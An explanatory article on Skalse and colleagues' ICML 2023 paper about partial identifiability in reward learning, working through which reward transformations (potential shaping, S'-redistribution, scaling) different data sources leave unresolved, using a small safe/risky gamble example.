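# Skalse et al.'s "Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning" (ICML 2023)

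## The question and the framework

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from data. A reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to each step an agent takes from state s, by action a, to next state s'. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to collect as much reward as it can. Writing a good reward function by hand is hard for complex tasks, so researchers try to infer one from expert demonstrations, people's scores for stretches of behaviour, or people's choices between two such stretches. Usually many reward functions fit the data equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind does not solve this problem, which is called partial identifiability, or ambiguity. For instance, a learner that sees only the best behaviour cannot distinguish between two reward functions for which that behaviour is the same.

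*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023) identifies which reward functions the common kinds of data cannot distinguish, and when this ambiguity does harm. Joar Skalse and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Stuart Russell, Alessandro Abate and Adam Gleave. They posted the first version on arXiv on 14 March 2022 and a revised version on 7 June 2023, ahead of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July.

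Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had already acknowledged this ambiguity in 2000, in the paper that formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning (learning a reward function from behaviour). They described its extent for a demonstrator who always acts optimally and a reward that depends only on the current state. Skalse's doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which reworks much of the same material, lists later results. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) studied a special class of environments, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied demonstrators who value randomness as well as reward, with rewards that don't depend on the next state. For most other data sources, nobody had worked out the extent of the ambiguity. There was also no common standard for choosing between sources, which Leike and colleagues had identified as an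 open problem in 2018.

### Markov decision processes

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of decisions made step by step. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities τ(s, a) over next states, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a terminal state, which ends the task, every action leads back to the same state with reward 0.

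In a small example, an agent starts in s0 and has two actions. "Safe" leads to the terminal state s1 with reward 1. "Risky" leads either to s1 with reward 4 or to another terminal state, s2, with reward −4, each with probability 1/2.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so here a single number, the probability of playing safe in s0, describes all the behaviour that matters. A trajectory is an infinite run of steps, and a fragment is a finite piece of one, possibly with no steps at all. The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards,

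G = R(s0, a0, s1) + γR(s1, a1, s2) + γ²R(s2, a2, s3) + …,

where the subscripts count time steps. An agent that plays risky and lands in the good terminal state has a return of 4, because every later reward is 0.

The Q-function Q(s, a) of a policy is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The value V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's choices in s, and the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better or worse a is than that average. Q⋆, V⋆ and A⋆ are these functions for an optimal policy. In the example, Q⋆(s0, safe) = 1 and Q⋆(s0, risky) = ½ · 4 + ½ · (−4) = 0. Playing safe is therefore optimal, so V⋆(s0) = 1, and A⋆ is 0 for safe and −1 for risky. Optimal advantages are never positive, and the optimal actions are exactly those whose advantage is 0.

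Skalse and colleagues make the idealising assumptions that the data are unlimited and that the learner has the right model of how they were generated. Unlimited trajectories from a policy give the learner the policy's action probabilities in every state the policy visits, and unlimited answers to the same question give the probability of each answer. The results are therefore upper bounds on what any algorithm can extract from the data. No finite sample can separate two reward functions that produce the same data in the limit. A sample may also be too small to separate reward functions that produce different data, but Skalse and colleagues leave sample size to later work.

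The assumption that the model is correct is the more limiting one. Skalse et al. point out that real demonstrators are unlikely to follow the formulas that learning algorithms assume, and a data source can have low ambiguity because the model assumed for it is implausible. In the extreme case, a person states the reward function and no ambiguity remains, but reward learning exists because people find that difficult.

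### One relation for data and for uses

The framework covers all reward functions on a fixed set of states and actions. A data source is a function f that maps a reward function R to what the learner would observe in the limit of infinite data if R were the true reward function, such as a policy or a table of choice probabilities. If the true reward function is R⋆, the learner observes f(R⋆) and settles on some reward function R′ with f(R′) = f(R⋆). The data give no reason to prefer one such R′ over another. So f divides the reward functions into classes, with R₁ and R₂ in the same class exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). This grouping is the invariance partition of f, and it fully describes the ambiguity that the data leave.

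A use of the learned reward is also a function g of the reward. If the purpose is to find optimal behaviour, for example, g(R) is the set of optimal policies for R. Learning R′ instead of R⋆ does no harm as long as g(R′) = g(R⋆). The invariance partition of g therefore groups reward functions into classes whose members are interchangeable for that purpose. The differences within a class are the ambiguity tolerance of that use.

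Since data sources and uses are the same kind of mathematical object, one relation covers both. Write f ⪯ g, "f is no more ambiguous than g", when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂) for all R₁ and R₂.

When f ⪯ g, every class in f's partition lies inside one class in g's. If f and g are both data sources, this means that f distinguishes every pair of reward functions that g distinguishes, so f is at least as informative. If g is a use, it means that any two reward functions that produce the same data also give the same result, so the data suffice for that use. In the example, let f be the expected reward of each action in s0 and let g be the best action. Then f ⪯ g, but the converse fails because someone who knows only that safe is best does not know by how much.

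By Proposition 2.3 of the paper, f ⪯ g if some h computes g from f, so that g(R) = h(f(R)) for every R. This is because f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies h(f(R₁)) = h(f(R₂)), which is g(R₁) = g(R₂). Anything computed from an object therefore inherits all of that object's ambiguity and may add more. If a Q-function is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is every policy computed from it. Skalse adds the converse, that f ⪯ g makes it possible in principle to compute g(R) from f(R). "Sufficient for the purpose" therefore means "contains the answer", although finding the answer may take a great deal of computation.

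The order is only partial, because two sources can each fail to distinguish reward functions that the other separates. Skalse and colleagues prove that using two such sources together leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone, since each is affected by some change to the reward that does not affect the other. For example, suppose one source gives the expected reward of each action in s0, and another gives only the reward for winning the gamble. If the gamble's expected reward is 0 and the reward for winning is 4, the reward for losing must be −4, which neither source reveals alone.

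### Changes to the reward

There are infinitely many reward functions, so nobody can list the classes of a partition. Skalse et al. instead describe the changes to a reward function that keep it in its class. They write that f "determines R up to" a set of transformations when f(R₁) = f(R₂) holds if and only if some transformation in the set turns R₁ into R₂. The "if" half means that these transformations leave the data unchanged, and the "only if" half means that any other change to the reward function changes the data. When a theorem names several kinds of transformation, the set also includes their combinations.

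**Potential shaping** is the oldest of these transformations. It takes a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced it to solve a practical problem. Engineers often add extra rewards to speed up training, and the additions can backfire. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that an agent learning to ride a bicycle, with a bonus for progress towards its goal, learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus for ever. A bonus in the form of a potential cannot do this, because along any trajectory the additions cancel:

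(γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)) + γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + γ²(γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)) + … = −Φ(s0).

Every trajectory from a given starting state loses the same amount, so the ranking of the agent's options does not change. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows a converse result that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. Such assumptions allow the wider classes below, most of which depend on known transition probabilities.

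In the 2023 paper, Φ must be 0 at terminal states, since otherwise the reward for staying there would no longer be 0. Without terminal states, adding a constant c to every reward is a potential shaping, with Φ(s) = c/(γ − 1) everywhere. But in a task that can end, a bonus for every step before the end may teach the agent to delay ending it. A potential is k-initial if it equals k at every starting state, and zero-initial if k = 0. In the safe/risky example, setting Φ(s0) = 1 subtracts 1 from each reward for leaving s0 and turns 1, 4, −4 into 0, 3, −5. The expected rewards become 0 for safe and −1 for risky, so safe is still better by 1.

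**S'-redistribution** changes how the reward is spread over possible next states while keeping its expected value for each state and action. If the gamble's rewards of 4 and −4 become x and −x, the expected reward of playing risky is still ½x − ½x = 0. The change is therefore an S'-redistribution for any x, even a million, or −4, which swaps the win and the loss. Shaping shifts the returns of all trajectories from a given state by the same amount, whereas redistribution changes the returns of individual trajectories but not their average, so demonstrations and trajectory comparisons leave different ambiguity about the reward. Many authors avoid redistribution by writing rewards as R(s, a), without the next state. Skalse et al. note that any reward function can be averaged into that form, but the result is equivalent to the original only under one set of transition probabilities, which matters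 when the environment changes.

A **mask** lets the reward vary freely on a given set of transitions. One natural set is the impossible transitions, which have probability 0, such as reaching s2 by playing safe. The set of unreachable transitions also includes every transition out of a state the agent can never reach. In the example, every state is reachable, so the two sets are the same.

**Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number. A **zero-preserving monotonic transformation** only has to preserve the order of the rewards of single transitions and keep zero at zero. It can otherwise change the distances between rewards arbitrarily.

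The broadest class for a planner is that of **optimality-preserving transformations**, which leave the set of optimal actions in every state the same. The formal definition requires a function Ψ of states such that the new reward R₂ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality exactly when a was optimal in s under the old reward. E is the expected value over the next state S'. This is the Bellman optimality equation in disguise. The optimal value function is the only function for which the best action in each state attains V⋆(s) = E[R + γV⋆(S')] and no action exceeds it, so Ψ must be the optimal value function of the new reward. One may choose new values for the non-terminal states freely and then set the rewards so that the old best actions attain them and all other actions fall short.

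| Transformation | What the rewards 1, 4, −4 can become | Wider class that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | 0, 3, −5 | Optimality-preserving |
| S'-redistribution | 1, 100, −100 | Optimality-preserving |
| Mask of impossible transitions | 1, 4, −4 (only the reward for reaching s2 by playing safe changes) | S'-redistribution |
| Positive scaling | 2, 8, −8 | Zero-preserving monotonic; optimality-preserving |
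| Zero-preserving monotonic | 1, 100, −4 | None of these |
| Optimality-preserving | 5, 2, 0 | None of these |

Zero-preserving monotonic transformations fall outside the optimality-preserving class because they can change which action is best. In the example's entry for them, the rewards keep their order, but the gamble is now worth ½ · 100 − ½ · 4 = 48, which makes risky the better action. A mask of unreachable transitions can fall outside the class too, since it may change which action is best in a state that the agent never visits. Because the example has only two actions, it doesn't show how much an optimality-preserving transformation can change. With a third action, an optimality-preserving transformation could reverse the ranking of the two worse ones, which no combination of shaping, redistribution and scaling can do.

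These classes are large. Skalse et al. count the independent directions in which each can move a reward function. In an environment with 10 non-terminal states and 3 actions, a reward function consists of 10 · 3 · 10 = 300 numbers. S'-redistribution can move it in 270 independent directions, and potential shaping in another 10. That leaves 20 quantities, two for each state, which are just enough to specify how the three actions in that state compare.

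## Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a demonstrator's policy, so the learner has to assume something about how that policy depends on the reward. Most algorithms make one of three assumptions, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* covers all three. Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally. Many later algorithms assume a Boltzmann-rational policy, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's optimal advantage), where the inverse temperature β > 0 sets how strongly the demonstrator avoids worse actions. Others assume a maximum causal entropy (MCE) policy, which maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness at each step, weighted by 1/β.

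In the safe/risky example, safe has advantage 0 and risky has advantage −1. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator plays safe with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. If all rewards double, the probability rises to 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881. An optimal demonstrator plays safe every time in both cases.

The MCE policy has the same probabilities here, because both actions end the task and allow equally random behaviour afterwards. In other cases the two noisy models can disagree. Skalse compares a direct train with a route that is slightly faster if the traveller catches every connection. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and β = 1, with two actions in every state. The direct train gives reward 1 and ends the task. The other route gives 0, then 1.2 for the right action at the connection or −100 for the wrong one. The connecting route has a discounted value of 0.9 · 1.2 = 1.08, so a Boltzmann-rational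 traveller takes it slightly more often, with probability 0.52. An MCE traveller takes the direct train with probability 0.63, because acting randomly loses nothing after the direct train but risks the −100 at the connection.

### What a Q-function fixes

Anyone who knows Q⋆ can compute the optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies. The MCE policy comes in the same way from the soft Q-function, which also counts the bonuses for future randomness. All three policies therefore inherit whatever ambiguity these Q-functions have. By Theorem 3.1, a Q-function determines the reward up to S'-redistribution. The proof starts from the Bellman equation for a policy,

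Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + γQ(S', A')],

where A' is the policy's action in the next state S'. Moving one term to the other side gives

E[R(s, a, S')] = Q(s, a) − γE[Q(S', A')].

If the policy, transition probabilities and discount rate are known, the Bellman equation can be rearranged to calculate the expected reward for each state and action from the Q-function. The Q-function therefore determines the expected rewards. They also determine the Q-function, because the Bellman equation has only one solution. The same rearrangement works for Q⋆ and the soft Q-function, with a different expression for the value of the next state.

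In the example, Q⋆(s0, risky) = 0 gives the gamble's expected reward but not its stakes. None of these three types of demonstrator can reveal whether the gamble is for 4 or for a million.

### Noisy demonstrators

A Boltzmann-rational policy reveals more than which action is best. The most probable action a⋆ in a state has advantage 0, and the other advantages follow from the log-probabilities:

A⋆(s, a) = (1/β) · [log π(a | s) − log π(a⋆ | s)].

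With the probabilities above, log 0.269 − log 0.731 = −1, which is the advantage of risky.

Potential shaping lowers Q⋆(s, a) and V⋆(s) by the same amount, Φ(s), so it leaves their difference, the advantage, unchanged. Conversely, if two reward functions have the same advantages, their Q-functions differ by an amount that depends only on the state. Shaping the first reward function with that amount as the potential makes the Q-functions equal, and by Theorem 3.1 any remaining difference between the reward functions is an S'-redistribution. A Boltzmann-rational policy therefore determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution, which is half of Theorem 3.3.

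The other half is the same result for MCE policies. An MCE policy takes actions with probability proportional to exp(β × soft Q-value). Adding a number B(s) to every soft Q-value in a state multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels when they are divided by their sum. No other change to the soft Q-values preserves the probabilities. By the soft Bellman equation, this shift amounts to potential shaping of the reward with Φ = −B, again up to S'-redistribution. The two models therefore leave the same ambiguity about the reward, even though they predict different behaviour.

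Both results assume that the learner knows β. If β is unknown, the data also do not determine the scale of the reward. For example, a demonstrator who plays safe with probability 0.881 could have the original rewards and β = 2, or doubled rewards and β = 1.

### Optimal demonstrators

An optimal policy shows only which actions are optimal. If the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability, the policy determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations (Theorem 3.2). This follows from the definition of these transformations, in which Ψ is the optimal value function of the new reward. The actions that attain Ψ are optimal under the new reward, and the definition requires them to be the same as the optimal actions under the old one.

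A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is more informative than a perfect one because it makes worse mistakes less often, so the frequency of a mistake shows how bad it is. Not all noise has this property. An epsilon-greedy demonstrator takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and otherwise a best action, choosing evenly among ties. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it takes the better action with probability 0.95 whether the other is worse by 0.001 or by 1,000. Its mistakes carry no information about how bad they are, so its data are exactly as ambiguous as those from an optimal demonstrator.

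| Rewards for safe, winning, losing | Advantage of safe over risky | Boltzmann-rational, β = 1: probability of safe | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1: probability of safe | Optimal actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, −4 (original) | 1 | 0.731 | 0.95 | Safe |
| 0, 3, −5 (potential shaping) | 1 | 0.731 | 0.95 | Safe |
| 1, 100, −100 (S'-redistribution) | 1 | 0.731 | 0.95 | Safe |
| 2, 8, −8 (positive scaling) | 2 | 0.881 | 0.95 | Safe |
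| 5, 2, 0 (optimality-preserving) | 4 | 0.982 | 0.95 | Safe |
| 0, 4, −4 (a tie) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both |

The advantage of Boltzmann noise depends on having enough data. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator choosing between two actions whose values differ by 10 picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices. A few hundred demonstrations would probably not include that mistake, so they would reveal little more about the size of the difference than demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator.

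The proviso about taking every optimal action matters because optimal actions can tie. If a demonstrator may leave some of them out, always playing safe no longer shows that risky is worse. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits this behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell pointed out this degenerate solution in 2000. The all-zero reward also breaks the division into classes, because it fits both a demonstrator who always plays safe and one who always plays risky. It would therefore have to share a class with reward functions that favour safe and with others that favour risky.

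Skalse and colleagues concede that the assumption may be demanding, but argue that violating it does little harm when the goal is to find an optimal policy. A learner who wrongly makes the assumption will conclude that the omitted actions are worse than the others. But the actions that look best under the learned reward are still truly optimal, so the resulting policy is optimal too.

Skalse et al. also assume that the demonstrator's policy depends only on which actions are optimal. Otherwise a demonstrator could encode the whole reward function in the decimal digits of the probability of choosing one optimal action over another.

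### Observing trajectories

So far the learner has seen the policy itself. In practice it sees trajectories, which reveal the policy only in the states that the demonstrator visits. This makes little difference for Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrators, which take every action with positive probability and so eventually visit every reachable state. By Theorem 3.4, their trajectories add only a mask of unreachable transitions to the ambiguity.

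Theorem 3.6 covers the case where an optimal demonstrator never visits some reachable states. The best actions must stay the same in the states it visits, but any set of actions may be best in the others. The rewards are still constrained, because entering an unvisited state must not become optimal. Suppose the agent in s0 has a third action, which leads to a new state s3 that the demonstrator never visits. If a learned reward function gives a return of 10 from s3, then with γ = 0.9 this adds 9 to the value of the third action. The reward for entering s3 must therefore be below −8 to keep that action worse than the safe action, which is worth 1.

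### The ranking of all policies

Optimal demonstrations are enough to find an optimal policy, but reinforcement learning often produces a suboptimal one. A learned reward function should therefore also rank suboptimal policies correctly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* left open which reward functions rank all policies the same way by expected return. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) showed that, in environments where every state is reachable, two reward functions give the same ranking exactly when they differ only by a combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling.

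The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these discounted frequencies by the expected rewards and adding up gives the policy's expected return, which is therefore a linear function of the frequencies. The frequencies vary freely enough that two linear functions can rank all policies identically only if

J₂ = aJ₁ + b, with a > 0,

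where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. Positive scaling accounts for a. Potential shaping accounts for b, since it lowers the return of every policy by the average potential of the starting states. By counting dimensions, Skalse and Abate then show that reward functions with identical expected returns for every policy differ only by S'-redistribution and by shaping whose average potential at the start is zero.

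Data from Boltzmann-rational or maximal causal entropy (MCE) demonstrators determine the reward function up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution, neither of which changes how it ranks policies. Data from optimal demonstrators almost never determine that ranking. Suppose an agent faces the safe/risky choice in two different states and should play safe in both. Optimal demonstrations do not show in which state a mistake would be worse. If training produces one policy that errs only in the first state and another that errs only in the second, the learner cannot tell which is better. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would make the worse mistake less often, so its data would show which one that is.

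More generally, optimal data cannot always determine the policy order because there are too many possible orders. In an environment with 10 states and 3 actions, there are infinitely many, but only 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, ways to assign each state a non-empty set of best actions. Skalse later found one exception that the 2023 theorem had missed, an environment with a single state and two actions. The only possible orders there are that the first action is better, that the second is better, or that they tie, and optimal data distinguish all three. The same is true of the original safe/risky example, because it contains only one real decision. In larger environments, optimal data can still determine the order for some reward functions, such as those that make every action optimal in every state.

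### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The main objection to these theorems is that people fit none of the three models. Psychologists have found, for example, that people discount the future hyperbolically, not at a constant rate, and that many are sensitive to risk. Researchers can build such findings into the models, and experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), which Skalse reviews, suggest that this helps. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward. More accurate models reduced those errors, though no realistic model will be exactly right.

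A learner also cannot infer both the reward and the model of how the demonstrator chooses from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that degenerate solutions remain even if the learner prefers simple explanations. For example, someone who always takes the safe option may prefer it and choose competently, or may prefer the risky option and always choose against their own preference.

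Skalse and Abate ask how wrong a model of the demonstrator can be before it leads to wrong conclusions. Let R⋆ be the demonstrator's true reward function, f the rule that the learner assumes links reward to behaviour, and g the rule that the demonstrator follows. The learner observes g(R⋆) and infers a reward function R′ with f(R′) = g(R⋆). The model is robust to the error if R′ always has the same optimal policies as R⋆ or, by a stricter standard, always ranks policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate also require that the demonstrator never behave in a way that is impossible under f.

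They show that if a model f meets the chosen standard when it is correct, it still meets that standard when the demonstrator actually follows g if and only if g(R) = f(t(R)) for some t that changes the reward but preserves what the standard requires. This means the demonstrator must behave as f predicts for some equivalent reward function.

If the learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the only error in that assumption that is guaranteed to preserve the policy order is a wrong temperature. Suppose the learner assumes β = 1 but the demonstrator has β = 2. The demonstrator chooses safe with probability 0.881, and the learner infers an advantage of 2 instead of 1. All the inferred advantages double, which does not change the policy order. The temperature may depend on the reward function, as it would for a person who takes more care when the stakes are higher overall, but it must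 be the same in every state. If a person is careful in one state and careless in another, the learner will overestimate how bad mistakes are in the first state relative to the second, and may rank imperfect policies wrongly.

Assuming Boltzmann rationality is safe for more kinds of demonstrator if only the optimal policies matter. The learner still infers the right ones if the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability and the most frequent actions in each state are exactly the best ones. Epsilon-greedy behaviour meets this condition when ε is strictly between 0 and 1. If the demonstrator chooses safe with probability 0.95, a learner who assumes β = 1 infers an advantage of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The size is wrong, but the learner correctly infers that safe is the better action. MCE behaviour does not always meet the condition. The MCE traveller above takes the direct train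 more often although the connecting route is better, so a learner who assumes Boltzmann rationality would wrongly infer that the direct train is better.

The MCE model likewise preserves the policy order if the weight on randomness is wrong, but not under any other error. Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the errors under which it preserves the optimal policies. The optimality model preserves neither the policy order nor the optimal policies under any error. This is partly because the standard is strict. If a demonstrator leaves out one of several equally good actions, that counts as a failure, although the learned reward still leads to an optimal policy.

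Skalse gives a reason to expect similar results for other noisy models. Suppose a small change in the reward never changes the policy abruptly, and multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes the policy. Then we can shrink any reward function towards zero without changing the policy, so every reward function must produce the same policy as the all-zero reward. For a model without abrupt changes to be useful, its policy must therefore depend on the reward's scale. Scale doesn't affect the policy order, so an error that changes only the inferred scale is harmless.

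Errors about the environment are more serious. Suppose the learner assumes a discount rate of 0.9 and the demonstrator's true rate is 0.95. At 0.9, shaping with a potential of 1,000 in one state does not change the predicted behaviour, so the learner cannot rule it out from the data. At the true rate, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and each entry into that state changes the return by 1,000 · (0.9 − 0.95) = −50, before discounting. The error grows with the potential, however close the two rates are. Skalse and Abate prove that no model unaffected by potential shaping is robust to a wrong discount rate, except in environments where actions do not affect the next state. Similarly, no model unaffected by S'-redistribution is robust to wrong transition probabilities.

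These results concern exact agreement, but Skalse found that a nearly correct model can also give a very wrong reward. Skalse measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for identical policy orders, to 1. Even a tiny error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities can lead to a distance of about 0.5 or more. Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. At β = 1, a demonstrator for whom safe is better by 0.001 chooses it with probability 0.50025. If the learner records 0.49975 instead, it infers the opposite preference.

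These are all worst cases. The reversal happens only if rewards are very close to zero, which Skalse considers unlikely, and the discounting example requires a learner that picks an extreme potential when a simpler reward function fits equally well. Real algorithms are usually biased toward some reward functions. Skalse and Abate discuss a bias toward sparse reward functions, which are zero on most transitions. If the true reward is probably sparse and the learner picks a sparse reward function whenever one fits, the model only has to be robust among sparse reward functions.

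Sparsity can also reduce the ambiguity that remains when the model is right. In the safe/risky example, infinitely many reward functions give safe a probability of 0.731 at β = 1. Only three of them have a single non-zero reward: 1 for playing safe, −2 for winning the gamble, or −2 for losing it. The original rewards were 1, 4 and −4, so a learner restricted to a single non-zero reward would exclude the true reward function.

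## Learning from returns and comparisons

Demonstrations cannot show whether the gamble is for 4 or a million, but someone who sees the agent win or lose can judge that outcome, either by scoring the whole episode or by saying which of two episodes went better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* works out what remains unknown about the reward function given such judgements, assuming people judge behaviour by its return.

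### Scores for whole episodes

If the learner sees the exact return of every trajectory that can occur from a starting state, it can determine the reward function up to zero-initial potential shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions (Theorem 3.7).

One direction follows because intermediate shaping terms cancel. Shaping therefore changes the return of a trajectory by −Φ(s0) and the return of an n-step fragment from s0 to sn by γⁿΦ(sn) − Φ(s0) (Lemma B.1). If Φ is zero at every starting state, all episodes keep their returns. The rewards of unreachable transitions don't affect these returns, since such transitions never occur in an episode.

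For the other direction, suppose two reward functions R and R′ give returns that differ by the same constant in every episode, G′ = G − k. Take any reachable state s and an n-step fragment ζ that leads to it from a starting state. If the agent continues from s along a trajectory ξ, the whole episode has return G(ζ) + γⁿG(ξ) under R, and likewise under R′. Subtracting one from the other gives

G(ξ) − G′(ξ) = [k − G(ζ) + G′(ζ)] / γⁿ.

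The right-hand side does not depend on what the agent does after s, and the left-hand side does not depend on how it reached s, so the difference depends only on s. We call it Φ(s). Comparing the returns before and after a single step gives R′(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is potential shaping. At a starting state ζ can be empty, so Φ = k there. This result is Lemma B.3, and Theorem 3.7 is the case k = 0.

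The timing of the reward within an episode remains unknown. Suppose a task has two steps with rewards 2 and 3, and γ = 0.9. Its return is 2 + 0.9 · 3 = 4.7. A potential of 1 at the middle state changes the rewards to 2.9 and 2, but the return is still 2.9 + 0.9 · 2 = 4.7. Q-values would distinguish the two cases, since the value at the middle state falls from 3 to 2, but they would not determine how much reward each outcome of a gamble gives.

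The safe/risky example has no middle state, so the returns 1, 4 and −4 are the rewards themselves. Because returns determine the reward for each outcome and not just the average, this kind of data also transfers better to an environment with different transition probabilities.

### Noisy comparisons

Exact scores are hard for people to give, so researchers more often ask which of two behaviours is better. The usual model of the answers, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes Boltzmann noise: a labeller picks ζ₂ over ζ₁ with probability

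exp(βG(ζ₂)) / [exp(βG(ζ₁)) + exp(βG(ζ₂))].

The logarithm of the odds is β[G(ζ₂) − G(ζ₁)], so a learner can work out the difference in return from how often the labeller gives each answer. In the example, winning the gamble has return 4 and playing safe has return 1, so with β = 1 a labeller picks winning with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.953. A learner that observes this frequency can recover the difference by calculating log(0.953/0.047) ≈ 3.

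The learner can compare every full trajectory with one reference trajectory and so recover all returns up to an unknown constant, the reference's return. Lemma B.3 identifies the reward changes that add a constant to all returns, so comparisons of full trajectories determine the reward up to k-initial potential shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions (Theorem 3.9). These comparisons cannot distinguish the rewards 1, 4, −4 from 0, 3, −5, because both sets have the same differences.

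Comparisons of fragments remove even this ambiguity. An empty fragment has return 0, so comparing it with a single step reveals that step's reward. For example, a labeller prefers playing safe to the empty fragment with probability 0.731 under the original rewards, but with probability 0.5 if the reward for safe is 0. Such comparisons determine the reward up to a mask of impossible transitions (Theorem 3.8), as do the exact returns of all fragments (Theorem C.11).

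As with noisy demonstrations, the scale of the reward is known only if β is known.

### Noiseless comparisons

A labeller who never makes a mistake reveals less, because the learner then knows how the outcomes rank but not how far apart they are. For example, changing the reward for winning from 4 to 10 keeps the ranking of every pair of fragments but raises the expected reward of playing risky from 0 to 3, making risky play the best action. So the learner cannot work out which action to take, even from unlimited noiseless comparisons.

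How much the ranking of fragments determines about the reward depends on the environment, so Theorem 3.10 gives bounds. The ranking never determines the scale of the reward or the rewards of impossible transitions. It always determines the rewards of possible transitions at least up to a zero-preserving monotonic transformation, because the fragments include single steps and the empty fragment. Their ranking fixes the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are positive, negative or zero.

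Skalse and colleagues give one environment that attains each bound. In the first, a single state has two actions, with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the lower-reward action twice gives a return of 1 + γ · 1, the same as taking the better action once. Any reward function with the same ranking must preserve this tie, so the better action's reward must be 1 + γ times the other's, and only the scale is unknown. In the second environment, the agent takes one step with a positive reward and then stays in place with reward 0. All fragments that include the rewarded step have the same return and all others have return 0, so the size of the reward doesn't affect the ranking. This ambiguity is harmless because the environment has only one action. The ambiguity does matter in the safe/risky environment, which also attains this bound because none of its fragments contains more than one non-zero reward.

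For noiseless comparisons of full trajectories, Skalse et al. prove only that the ambiguity includes k-initial shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable transitions (Theorem 3.11). The more frequent answer in noisy comparisons determines the noiseless ranking, so any change to the reward that preserves the noisy comparisons also preserves the ranking. Positive scaling preserves the ranking too. The true ambiguity can be larger. In the example, replacing 4 with 10 keeps the order of the three outcomes, but it is neither shaping nor scaling.

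### Preferences between lotteries

People's choices between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories, can also show how far apart outcomes are, without relying on noise. Suppose playing safe has a return of 1, winning 4 and losing −4, and a person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected return. Offered a choice between playing safe and a gamble that wins with probability p and otherwise loses, the person is indifferent when 4p − 4(1 − p) = 1, which gives p = 5/8. If winning were worth 10, they would be indifferent at p = 5/14. Their choices therefore distinguish the two cases even if they make no mistakes.

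By Theorem 3.12, preferences between all lotteries over trajectories determine the reward up to k-initial shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable transitions. The proof treats the return as a utility function and applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that preferences between lotteries determine such a function up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. Adding a constant to the return corresponds to k-initial shaping of the reward (Lemma B.3), and multiplying the return by a positive number corresponds to scaling the reward by that number (Lemma B.4). Every policy produces a lottery over trajectories, so these preferences include the ranking of all policies.

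| Data (β known where there is noise) | 1, 4, −4 or 0, 3, −5? | 1, 4, −4 or 2, 8, −8? | 1, 4, −4 or 1, 10, −4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns of full trajectories | Distinguishes | Distinguishes | Distinguishes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Does not | Distinguishes | Distinguishes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Distinguishes | Distinguishes | Distinguishes |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | Does not | Does not | Does not |
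| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Distinguishes | Does not | Does not |
| Preferences between lotteries | Does not | Does not | Distinguishes |

Only the last column concerns a change that affects the best action.

### Ranking trajectories that cannot happen

A later theorem, in Skalse and Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), seems to contradict Theorem 3.10. It applies to rewards that depend on the state and action, and to noiseless rankings of every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those the environment makes impossible. If γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all these sequences identically, their returns differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so the reward functions differ only by k-initial potential shaping and positive scaling.

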